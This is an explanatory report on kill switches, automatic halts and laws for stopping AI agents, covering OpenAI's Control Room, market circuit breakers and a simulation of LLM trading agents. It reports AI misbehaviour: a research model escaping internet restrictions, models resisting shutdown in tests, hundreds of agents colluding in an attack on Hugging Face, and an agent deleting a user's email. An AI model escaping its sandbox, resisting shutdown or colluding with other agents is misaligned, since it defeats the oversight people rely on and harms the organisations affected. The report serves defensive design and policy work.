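In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions in its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the company's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

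The system detected the problem and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but neither the alert nor the acknowledgement stopped the agent. An alert screen should show whether the agent has stopped, and acknowledging an alert should not count as handling it.

OpenAI paused some of its work with its most capable models and resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central service that can stop any job in its research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

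1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the engine refuses all its later requests.

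The stop takes at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The delay occurs because the system caches approvals, so it can reuse a recent one for a short time instead of checking every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because every job needs the engine, and it has far fewer versions to protect than research code, which varies between teams and changes often. The control works without the job's cooperation, which matters because some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, as Antena 3's *Cercetatorii susțin ca Chatgpt o3 a ocolit oprirea sa într-un test controlat* reports.

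Control Room also fails closed, meaning the engines reject every request while the service is down. An attacker therefore can't keep a job running by disabling Control Room, but an ordinary outage stops everyone's research. The Insider reports that this rule applied first to research on frontier models, the most advanced ones, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

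The 35-second limit applies only to the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's code may keep running after Control Room has cut off the model. If the model had already written a script to delete files, as OpenClaw apparently did in Summer Yue's inbox, the script could finish. CIOL also says OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

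### CrowdStrike's gateway and the NCSC's advice

Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so a company that uses its own AI agents needs a different tool. The security company CrowdStrike offers a "kill switch" in the AI gateway of its Falcon Guardian product. The switch can cut off access to chosen models and providers, and CrowdStrike lists blocking by type of agent as "coming soon".

This is a recent addition. In September CrowdStrike was still saying it would provide the gateway, and SiliconANGLE reported that an executive, asked about a kill switch for rogue agents, said the company didn't have one in the form customers might expect.

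Blocking a provider is useful if one of its models develops a fault, but it is an imprecise way to stop a single agent. If fifty agents use the same model, blocking its provider to stop one also stops the other forty-nine. A manager may hesitate to do that after one alert.

| System | What it stops | Narrowest target | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill function under RTS 6 | Pending orders | One order | New orders, unless the firm blocks them |
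| OpenAI's Control Room | Model output | One research job | The job's own code |
| CrowdStrike's gateway | Access to models | One model or provider | Agents that don't go through the gateway |

No system in the table covers the whole stopping procedure. A company that buys CrowdStrike's switch, for example, still has to cancel pending payments with its bank.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. The NCSC also recommends a distinct identity for each agent and credentials that expire quickly. If the owner misses a short-lived credential during a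 stop, it will soon expire on its own.

For riskier uses, the NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for the agent's activity and to monitor it in real time. It also advises organisations to make their agents easy for others to identify. In OpenAI's Medicare case, Services Australia could have used this identification to work out whom to ask to stop the agent.

The advice followed several incidents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* mentions a government-backed assessment in July, in which researchers counted 19 cases, across 10 test runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. The advice is a short list of precautions that the NCSC plans to replace with formal guidance. It doesn't specify how fast "immediately" is, so each owner has to work out what delay is acceptable.

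### How much can happen before the stop

The limit described earlier, *r* × *v* × *T*, needs one addition when the throttle is a token bucket, because the agent may start with a full bucket of *b* tokens. If the bucket gains *r* tokens a second and no action can exceed *v*, the most the agent can spend before a stop takes effect is

(*b* + *rT*)*v*.

The time *T* runs from the first wrong action until nothing more can take effect. Suppose the bucket holds 20 tokens and gains two a second, and each payment can be up to $500. Suppose also that staff or software take 60 seconds to detect the problem, and that the stop takes another 35 seconds, the same as Control Room's maximum.

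| Part of the total | Payments | Most the agent could spend |
|---|---|---|
| Full bucket at the start | 20 | $10,000 |
| 60 seconds to detect the problem | 120 | $60,000 |
| 35 seconds for the stop to take effect | 70 | $35,000 |
| Total | 210 | $105,000 |

Lowering the rate limit is often a better way to reduce this total than stopping the agent faster. If OpenAI cut the 35 seconds to zero, the same improvement here would still leave $70,000 in payments. If the bucket instead gained one token every ten seconds, the agent could make at most 29 payments, worth $14,500, in the original 95 seconds. The slower rate would suit a company that pays a few hundred invoices a day and requires only a change of settings.

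Holding payments before release can help even more. If the bank holds each one for *h* seconds, only payments submitted in the first *T* − *h* seconds have taken effect when the stop arrives. When *h* is shorter than *T*, the limit becomes

(*b* + *r*(*T* − *h*))*v*.

A 60-second hold reduces the total to 90 payments, or $45,000. A two-minute hold reduces it to zero, because all 210 payments are still pending after 95 seconds. The hold works only if the stop cancels everything in the queue. A two-minute delay hardly matters for supplier invoices, so a hold is probably the least disruptive protection available.

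The time people take to decide can easily exceed both the detection time and the technical delay. If staff used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for investigating an alert, *T* would be 1,895 seconds and the limit would rise to $1.9 million. A failed stop like the one in September, with *T* at two and a half hours, would raise it to about $9 million. An owner who wants time to investigate could pause the agent first.

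With several agents, the limit applies to each bucket separately. Fifty agents with the settings in the table could spend $5.25 million before one order stopped them all, unless they also shared an exposure budget. The formula also doesn't bound harm that depends little on the payment's size, such as a confidential file attached to the first message. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in an NCSC statement that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough". The gate has to stop the first attempt at any action that can't be undone.

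### Half-finished work

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving 400 customer records to a new system, deleting each old record after copying it. If the owner stops it after 180, staff have two incomplete databases, and one customer's record may exist in both or neither. Cordon's temporary copy avoids this for local files, because the software can discard all the changes together.

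Outside services are harder to handle. Atomix labels the result of each abandoned task to show what remains. "Clean" means that every compensation worked, "leaked" means that an irreversible action had already gone out, and "unresolved" means that a compensation failed or left something behind, such as a cancellation fee. Another label marks a partial commit, such as when the first of two emails goes out and the second fails. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software can make separate services act together if the services don't support it.

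Some actions should be allowed to finish. If an agent has bought shares in one company and is about to sell shares in another to balance the risk, blocking the sale may leave its owner more exposed than before. The owner can list such pairs in advance and let the runtime complete the second half. The list should be short and the agent must not be able to edit it, or a hijacked agent could describe any payment as the second half of a pair.

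The stopped agent shouldn't carry out the compensations, even though it may have the most information about what it did. It might repeat the error, and restoring its credentials would undo the stop. The runtime or a person should carry them out instead and record each refund under the original payment's ID, so that two people don't both refund the same customer.

### Stand-down drills

An owner can't be sure that a stop works until someone has tried it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and then checks that the agent has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The article argues that organisations should give agents no access to their systems until they are sure that the agents will obey an order to stop. But an organisation can't be sure that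 an agent will obey, so a drill should check that the stop works even if the agent ignores the order.

The article also recommends that organisations test agents as a team. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. A test that stopped each agent on its own would not have shown whether the others would continue its work.

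A drill for a company's payment agents could go as follows:

1. Start the agents on ordinary tasks in test accounts, with at least one sub-agent, one running script and one scheduled payment.
2. Send a numbered one-cent payment every second through every route that the agents can use.
3. Order the stop at a time the staff on duty don't expect.
4. Find the last payment that took effect after the order, using the bank's records.
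5. Try to restart an agent without authorisation.

The bank's records matter because, as Gulf News warns, a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while other services are still processing earlier instructions. The drill also measures how long a stop takes. If the last payment goes through four minutes after the order instead of 35 seconds, the limit in the earlier example rises from $105,000 to $310,000. The numbers on the payments show which route stayed open.

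The company should repeat the drill whenever it adds a tool, a supplier or a kind of sub-agent, because each may give the agents a new route for taking actions. It should also run a drill with the control service switched off. If the agents can still make payments, the stop fails open, and an outage or an attacker could disable it when the company needs it.

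## Triggering a halt automatically

An automatic halt, also called a circuit breaker, uses software to measure something, such as a price or the number of failed requests, and stop the activity when the measurement passes a threshold. It doesn't wait for a person to order the stop, which even a well-rehearsed manual procedure requires.

A halt should be automatic if an agent could do more harm while someone decides than a needless pause would. The payment agent in the stopping example can spend $1,000 a second at its permitted rate, or $300,000 if a manager takes five minutes to respond. A needless ten-minute pause would only make some invoices a little late. For an agent that drafts two contracts a day, an alert is enough, because a manager has hours to read it.

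A market crash can be over before anyone has understood it. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" that briefly stop trading, because computers were trading in nanoseconds. Chilton was a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

Whoever builds an automatic halt has to choose:

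- the signal, which is what the software measures
- the threshold at which it stops the activity
- the scope, meaning which agents, actions or products stop
- the duration of the halt
- the conditions for a restart

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market fell by about 9 per cent and recovered within an hour. The SEC and the CFTC traced the crash to one investor's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used an algorithm that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such an algorithm can accelerate its own selling, because volume often rises when prices fall sharply.

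The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports. At 2:45:28 an automatic control called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds on CME, the exchange that lists the contract. Prices stabilised and then rose, even though the algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that Stop Logic is meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Duffy (2010) testified for CME that the contract reopened at 1,056.75 points and rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. Staff of the SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the rebound from the pause. The pause gave buyers time to enter orders, but the timing doesn't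 prove that it caused the recovery, because a halt that triggers at an extreme price will often come just before a rebound anyway.

The scope of a halt matters too, because when one exchange slows trading, sellers can send their orders to others, where there may be fewer buyers. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a falling stock, but other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this made the crash worse. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require brief pauses and uniform price limits across all markets. CME Group's current control, described in *Velocity Logic*, can pause a whole group of related futures and their options when one leading contract moves too fast.

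### Limit Up-Limit Down

After the crash, US exchanges tried out a pause for single stocks and then replaced it with Limit Up-Limit Down. It started as a pilot in 2013 and became permanent in 2019. The LULD Plan website explains how it works:

1. Software calculates a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. This is the reference price, which changes only when the average has moved by at least 1 per cent.
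2. It sets a band around the reference price. For most large stocks the band is 5 per cent either side, so a stock with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.
3. If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state". Trading continues normally if buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel, within 15 seconds.
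4. Otherwise the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

The mechanism therefore combines a price collar, which blocks a mistaken price at once, with a halt, which gives traders time to respond to a larger change. Most limit states never lead to a halt. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), over 90 per cent end in less than five seconds.

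| Choice | CME's pause in 2010 | Limit Up-Limit Down for large stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Stop-loss orders about to trade at extreme prices | Price compared with its five-minute average |
| Threshold | The edge of the range in which CME lets trades stand | 5 per cent, for 15 seconds |
| Scope | One futures contract | One stock, on every exchange |
| Duration | Five seconds | Five minutes, or longer if extended |
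| Restart | Automatic | An auction on the stock's main exchange |

The exchanges had to correct several of these choices. They had doubled the width of the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, when prices move most. But when the bands narrowed at 9:45, trading in some stocks paused even though their prices were not volatile. The exchanges dropped the wider bands in 2019, although their analysis suggested that limit states in that period could quadruple. They expected traders to adjust their prices to the narrower bands, and the SEC asked them to check whether this happened.

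Bad reference prices caused other needless pauses. If nobody traded a stock at the opening, the software took its first reference price from a quote, which could be far from a realistic price. The number of pauses dropped significantly once the exchanges changed how that price was set.

The process for restarting trading also needed improvement, because on 24 August 2015 stocks reopened at poor prices and paused again, some repeatedly. Since 2017, trading has resumed only after the main exchange holds an auction, which collects orders and finds one price for all of them. If the auction takes longer than planned, the exchange gradually widens the range of prices it will accept.

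### How three models react to bad news

AI agents could cause a crash if many of them sell the same stock at once. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena measured how three language models trade, then simulated a market of agents that trade as those models did. The models were gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini).

Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description gave recent prices for one of three stocks and said that the agent held 300 shares, which it either had just bought or was holding at a 3 per cent loss. The price had changed by between −6 and +6 per cent in five minutes. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model then had to buy, sell or hold.

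The researchers also tested four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model sold. When a model sold, it almost always sold the whole position.

| News | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Fake press release about Emulex, 2000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tweet from the hacked account of the Associated Press, 2013 | Under 4 | 99 | 96 |
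| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4 | 99 | 90 |
| Fake tweet from Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0 | 25 | 97 |

Luna usually replied that the Associated Press and Pentagon items needed confirmation, but it didn't apply the same caution to the press release. When the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time and often identified the hack. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold 96 per cent of the time. Gemini had probably learned about that hoax in training, which wouldn't help against a new one.

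The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases where the price had just fallen 6 per cent and its position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

### Up to 800 agents and one stock

The simulated market contains one stock, worth $100 throughout, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. It has up to 800 agents, each holding 300 shares. Each agent makes a decision every four minutes, about as long as TradingAgents takes, and the agents' decisions are staggered. The agents buy and sell with the probabilities measured for one of the three models, and an agent that sells places one order for all its shares.

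Other traders push the price back towards $100. For each dollar that it falls below that value, they buy 80 shares a second. During steady selling, the price therefore settles roughly where their purchases match the sales:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

The researchers tested three shocks, each starting at minute ten. The first was the invented headline, which lowers the price by only 0.1 per cent if there are no agents. The second was a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated price fell by 2.6 per cent. The third shock imitated the 2010 crash by selling 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. The formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulated price fell by 9.2 per cent.

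After the headline, 400 DeepSeek agents have about the same number of shares to sell as the ten-minute program, but they sell them in four minutes. The price should fall by nearly $6, according to the formula. The simulated price fell by 9.6 per cent on average, probably because the agents sell in blocks and because each sale moves the price more once the market has become volatile. The agents' owners ended up 5.2 per cent worse off than if they had held their shares. An attacker who had sold the stock short before publishing the headline would have made money without hacking any of the agents.

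The researchers defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 per cent. The headline caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92 per cent of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

They then tested these controls:

- **A rule-based freeze.** The agents can send no new orders for ten minutes after the price falls unusually fast. The threshold is a fall within 60 seconds of more than three standard deviations, a measure of how much the price normally varies in that time.
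- **Hard loss limits.** An agent must stop trading once it has lost 3 per cent of the value of a full position. It also can't hold more than 300 shares.
- **A second source.** Agents can act on a headline only if another source confirms it.
- **The exchange pause.** This is a simplified version of Limit Up-Limit Down, with a 5 per cent band.

The table shows how far the price fell with 400 DeepSeek agents, as the average of the deepest fall in each run.

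| Control | Fake headline | Ten-minute sell program | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Rule-based freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze, loss limits and second source | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

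Without the exchange pause, the headline figures were almost the same for all three models. In the other two shocks, Luna's agents added nothing to the fall because they don't react to prices, and Gemini's added less than DeepSeek's.

The freeze works because sales by only a few agents are enough to trigger it. Their orders push the price down sharply, and the rule then blocks the remaining agents' orders without any model having to make a decision first. The loss limits act later, because an agent that sells in response to the headline hasn't yet lost anything. They mainly stop agents that are still waiting to decide when the price has already fallen by about 3 per cent. A halt that depended on losses also came too late in the earlier simulation of fifty purchasing agents.

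Checking a second source prevents the headline crash entirely but does nothing when agents react to prices. The check also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88 per cent of runs. Checking only who published a report would probably not have stopped the real hoaxes, because they came through a news agency's account, apparently verified accounts and a press-release service.

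### Why the exchange pause didn't start

The exchange pause never started in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. In most of them, the price fell far enough to count as a flash crash, but the reference price fell too.

Suppose the price holds at $100 for a minute and then falls steadily to $92 over four minutes. The average over those five minutes is $96.80, and the lower edge of the band is 5 per cent below that, at $91.96. The price has fallen 8 per cent without reaching the lower edge, where it would have to stay for 15 seconds to start a pause.

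A price collar that follows a supplier's rising prices has the same weakness. The freeze avoids it by comparing the fall within a single minute with the stock's normal variation. Its threshold is therefore much lower than 5 per cent, and it triggers early in the fall.

The exchange pause did trigger in the crash modelled on 2010, about twice per run. It reduced the fall from 17.3 to 12.9 per cent, while either the freeze or the loss limits reduced it to 9.2 per cent, the same as without agents. But the comparison is a little unfair to the exchanges, because their pause has to cover everyone who trades a stock. A threshold as low as the freeze's would constantly interrupt people who had done nothing unusual.

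### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

The loss limits in the table stop an agent from trading and leave it holding its shares. Many investors instead use a stop-loss order, which sells the shares. In a test of stop-loss orders with the same 3 per cent threshold, 400 of 450 shocks turned into collapses in which the price fell by more than half.

The cause is a chain reaction. When the price falls by 3 per cent, the first agents sell, which pushes the price past other agents' thresholds and makes them sell too. The freeze didn't help, because the stop-loss orders used the broker's prices and bypassed it. With both in place, the crash like the one in 2010 still became a collapse in all 150 runs.

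Real markets have had similar chain reactions. Aldridge and Krawciw cite the "Quant Meltdown" of August 2007, when one or more large funds had to sell shares quickly. Other funds with similar holdings then lost money, although they had no formal connection to the sellers.

Halting an agent could trap its owner in a falling stock, so the researchers tested the controls with a true report that lowered the stock's value by 8 per cent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1 per cent of the new value.

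However, the stock in this test lost value only once. If bad news kept arriving, a halted agent would keep losing money, because the limit caps its trading but not its loss. The agent should alert its owner when it halts, who can then decide whether to sell. A single investor with a small holding can probably still use a stop-loss safely. The danger arises when many agents hold the same stock and use similar thresholds, and an owner usually can't tell how many others there are.

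### The cost of false halts

The freeze also triggered when nothing was wrong. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Since each halt lasts ten minutes, the Gemini agents couldn't trade for up to 24 minutes of the hour on average.

The agents' own trades probably caused most of these halts. An order for 300 shares moves the price by about 12 cents in calm conditions, while the simulation's random price changes add up to less than 8 cents in a typical minute. Two or three agents selling close together could therefore push the price past a threshold of three standard deviations. Gemini's agents trade more in calm markets because they buy after small falls.

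Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the loss limits also in place, the fall in every shock was still within 1.5 percentage points of what it would have been without agents.

With both controls, the Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour dropped from 9.8 to 4.1 per cent of their holdings. The position cap probably caused much of this drop, because an agent that already held 300 shares couldn't buy any more. When the researchers raised the cap to 600 shares, the agents traded as much as they had without controls, and the loss limits protected the market almost as well.

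### Decision times and market depth

Staggering the agents' decisions made a crash less likely. When each agent made decisions at its own interval, between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents, but in 97 per cent with 600. Splitting each sale into smaller orders also raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but a larger group still caused one.

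Faster agents made the price fall further. In the crash resembling the one in 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents pushed the price down by 35.9 per cent when they made a decision every minute, compared with 17.3 per cent when they made one every four minutes. The faster agents could react to the falling price sooner, and they sold as it fell. A faster model therefore can't replace a rule-based halt.

The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on market depth, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents still caused a crash in every headline run. That is about 1 per cent of the accounts with AI trading agents that the retail broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But all 1,500 agents would have to hold the same stock and react alike, which is unlikely for a large company and easier to imagine for a small company that is popular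 online.

Across 15 variations of the market and the agents, the freeze and loss limits together kept every fall within 1.1 percentage points of the level without agents. The researchers also replaced Luna's measured probabilities with live decisions by the model during the ten minutes after the headline, and the results were almost the same.

A simulation of one stock can't show how a crash spreads. In the 2010 Flash Crash, the fall spread from futures to a large share fund and to individual stocks. An agent that has to stop trading one stock might also sell another to raise cash. The simulation also keeps the traders who push the price back to $100 in the market throughout, although real traders can leave. By 2:45:28 on the day of the Flash Crash, orders waiting to buy the share fund had fallen to a quarter of their morning level, according to FOW.

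The simulated agents also all had the same freeze. Real agents use different brokers, and the simulation doesn't show what happens if only some brokers install a freeze, or whether traders would rush to sell when they expected a halt. The results are good evidence that a fast rule outside the model can work, but they don't establish what threshold a broker should use for a particular stock.

### Signals for agents outside trading

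An agent that pays invoices or answers customers has no market price to monitor, but its gateway can measure other things. The thresholds in the table are examples that each owner would have to adjust to the agent's normal work.

| Signal | Possible threshold | Harmless cause | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed calls | 8 in a block of 50 | A supplier's website is down | Automatic, after test calls succeed |
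| Repeated actions | 3 identical payments in a day | Three separate orders at the same price | A person checks the payments |
| Spending | Three times the busiest hour of the past three months | Year-end purchases | A person approves the total |
| Refusals by the gate | 5 in ten minutes | A limit that is too tight | A person reads the reasons |

The number of false halts depends on how many agents the rule covers. Suppose 2 per cent of calls normally fail, and the gateway checks them in blocks of 50. If five or more failures in a block trigger a halt, each block has about a 0.3 per cent chance of causing a false one. A company whose agents make 50,000 calls a day has 1,000 blocks, so it would get about three false halts every day. With a threshold of eight failures, it would get one roughly every five months.

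The higher threshold delays the halt only slightly when something really breaks. If half of all calls start failing, the eighth failure comes after about 16 calls, compared with 10 for the fifth. This calculation assumes that ordinary failures are independent, but they often cluster, for example during a brief network fault, so the company should also test the rule on its own records. It can first log how often the rule would have triggered, without stopping anything.

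As with any limit, each signal should come from a source the agent can't alter. Aldridge and Krawciw propose a stop based on confidence measured inside the model instead of the confidence the model states, but it could still miss a confident mistake. A count of payments or errors is therefore a better starting point. Automatic halts are also vulnerable to the denial-of-governance attacks described earlier. For example, an attacker could send hundreds of malformed requests to a customer-service agent. Limiting the halt to the affected tool or customer keeps the agent available to everyone else.

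### Restarting, and stopping safely

An agent can restart automatically if the cause of the halt, such as a supplier's outage, is likely to pass on its own. The agent makes no calls while it is halted, so there is no current error rate to show whether the problem is over. The gateway can instead send a harmless test call every minute and let the agent resume after several have succeeded. The condition for restarting should be stricter than the one for stopping. If a halt starts when 16 per cent of calls fail and ends as soon as the rate drops to 15 per cent, the agent may stop and start all day. After a second or third halt in a day, a person should take over.

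If the agent may have received false information, such as a false headline, waiting won't fix the problem, because the agent may resume with the same information and repeat its mistake. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends saving a copy of the agent's memory, rerunning the day's work with clean data to find what misled it, and restarting with lower limits. Anything doubtful should stay out of the agent's long-term memory until someone has checked it.

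An immediate stop can do harm, as with the half-moved customer records in the previous section. If a hospital lets an agent adjust how fast a pump gives a patient a drug, switching off the pump could harm the patient. The halt should therefore block further changes, keep the pump at a rate a doctor has approved and call a nurse. Likewise, an agent updating a company's servers should finish updating the current server, or restore its old version, before halting.

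The owner has to define these safe states before the agent starts work, because an automatic halt leaves no time to work them out. If a task has no safe stopping point, the software should check the signals first and not start the task if any of them is close to its threshold.

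## What the law requires, and how far trading rules fit AI agents

The owner of an AI agent can usually decide whether to give it a throttle, a kill function or a safe state, while a European trading firm must have limits on its programs and check them every year. In 2026 legislators and regulators proposed several duties for AI systems in general, but few are binding yet.

### Yearly checks for trading firms

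The European Commission's RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, so it covers a bank's AI trading agent just as it covers an older program. Article 9 requires the firm to carry out a yearly review of its algorithms, approval procedures and plans for system failures. The risk management function reports on the results, internal audit checks the report and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. Article 10 also requires the firm to stress test its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. Trading venues have a similar yearly duty under RTS 7. The UK kept its own version of both regulations when it left the EU.

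In the US, a broker's chief executive must certify each year that the firm's controls comply with the Market Access Rule. A yearly review is useful only if it covers what would happen when a system fails, which Knight's initial assessment did not.

RTS 6 binds firms but not their customers, and brokers now let customers connect their own AI agents. Robinhood opened accounts for AI agents in July 2026 and attracted at least 50,000 users within a month, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). The company told Adoni that customers are solely responsible for how they build their agents and what the agents do. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer Adoni interviewed, thinks existing algorithmic trading rules could apply in some cases, for example when an agent chooses the price, quantity or timing of an order. For now, she expects most of the control to come from the brokers' own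 risk and engineering teams.

### The Bank of England on human review

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that it is unrealistic to have a person review, approve or change each action at the speed of agentic trading, according to Adoni. The alternatives under study include kill switches and circuit breakers. She was answering questions, so her remark indicates what the Bank is considering and is not a rule or a formal proposal.

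A single agent can be slow enough for a person to supervise. TradingAgents takes more than four minutes to make a decision, so someone could probably review each one. But 400 agents at that pace would make about 100 decisions a minute, and they may all be reacting to the same headline. Breeden also warned that agents could follow one another. Of ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect an agent, nine allow Claude, so many customers may be using the same model.

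Trading programs have made decisions without people for years, so it is reasonable to ask why AI agents need anything new. Goldstein (2026), speaking at the same forum, argued that AI agents differ from earlier technologies because they act autonomously and make their own decisions. Their autonomy is a good reason to keep the limits outside the model, but it doesn't show that the limits have to differ from those for trading programs.

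### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement was to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

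Few of the agents described so far would need the button even then. Aristidou points out that the Act has no separate category for agents and doesn't classify AI trading as high-risk, though she warns that this could change. The Act would cover a lender's agent that decides who gets a loan, but probably not one that pays the lender's invoices.

Article 14 also relies on a person to press the stop button. It doesn't require a cap on what the system can do before that happens, so a payment agent could comply and still spend the $105,000 in the earlier example before the stop took effect.

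### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A company has duties if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary would update these definitions every year.

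A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The Secretary could order a shutdown or another proportionate step only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes:

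- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- a model hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last item is very broad. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the item's wording sets no minimum level of harm. It could therefore cover Summer Yue's agent, which pursued a goal she did not intend when it deleted her email. A court might read the definition more narrowly because of the examples that follow it, which involve critical infrastructure and tampering with safety controls.

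In another respect the definition may be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left that environment, but a company could argue the opposite. The bill ought to settle the point, since it is about agents that escape from tests.

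The bill would require companies to report a covered incident to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but it wouldn't require them to tell the victim. If the bill had been law and the Medicare breach had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

The U.S. Congress's record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*, shows it in committee, and in late September The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described it as stalled. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

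### The Senate, California and other bills

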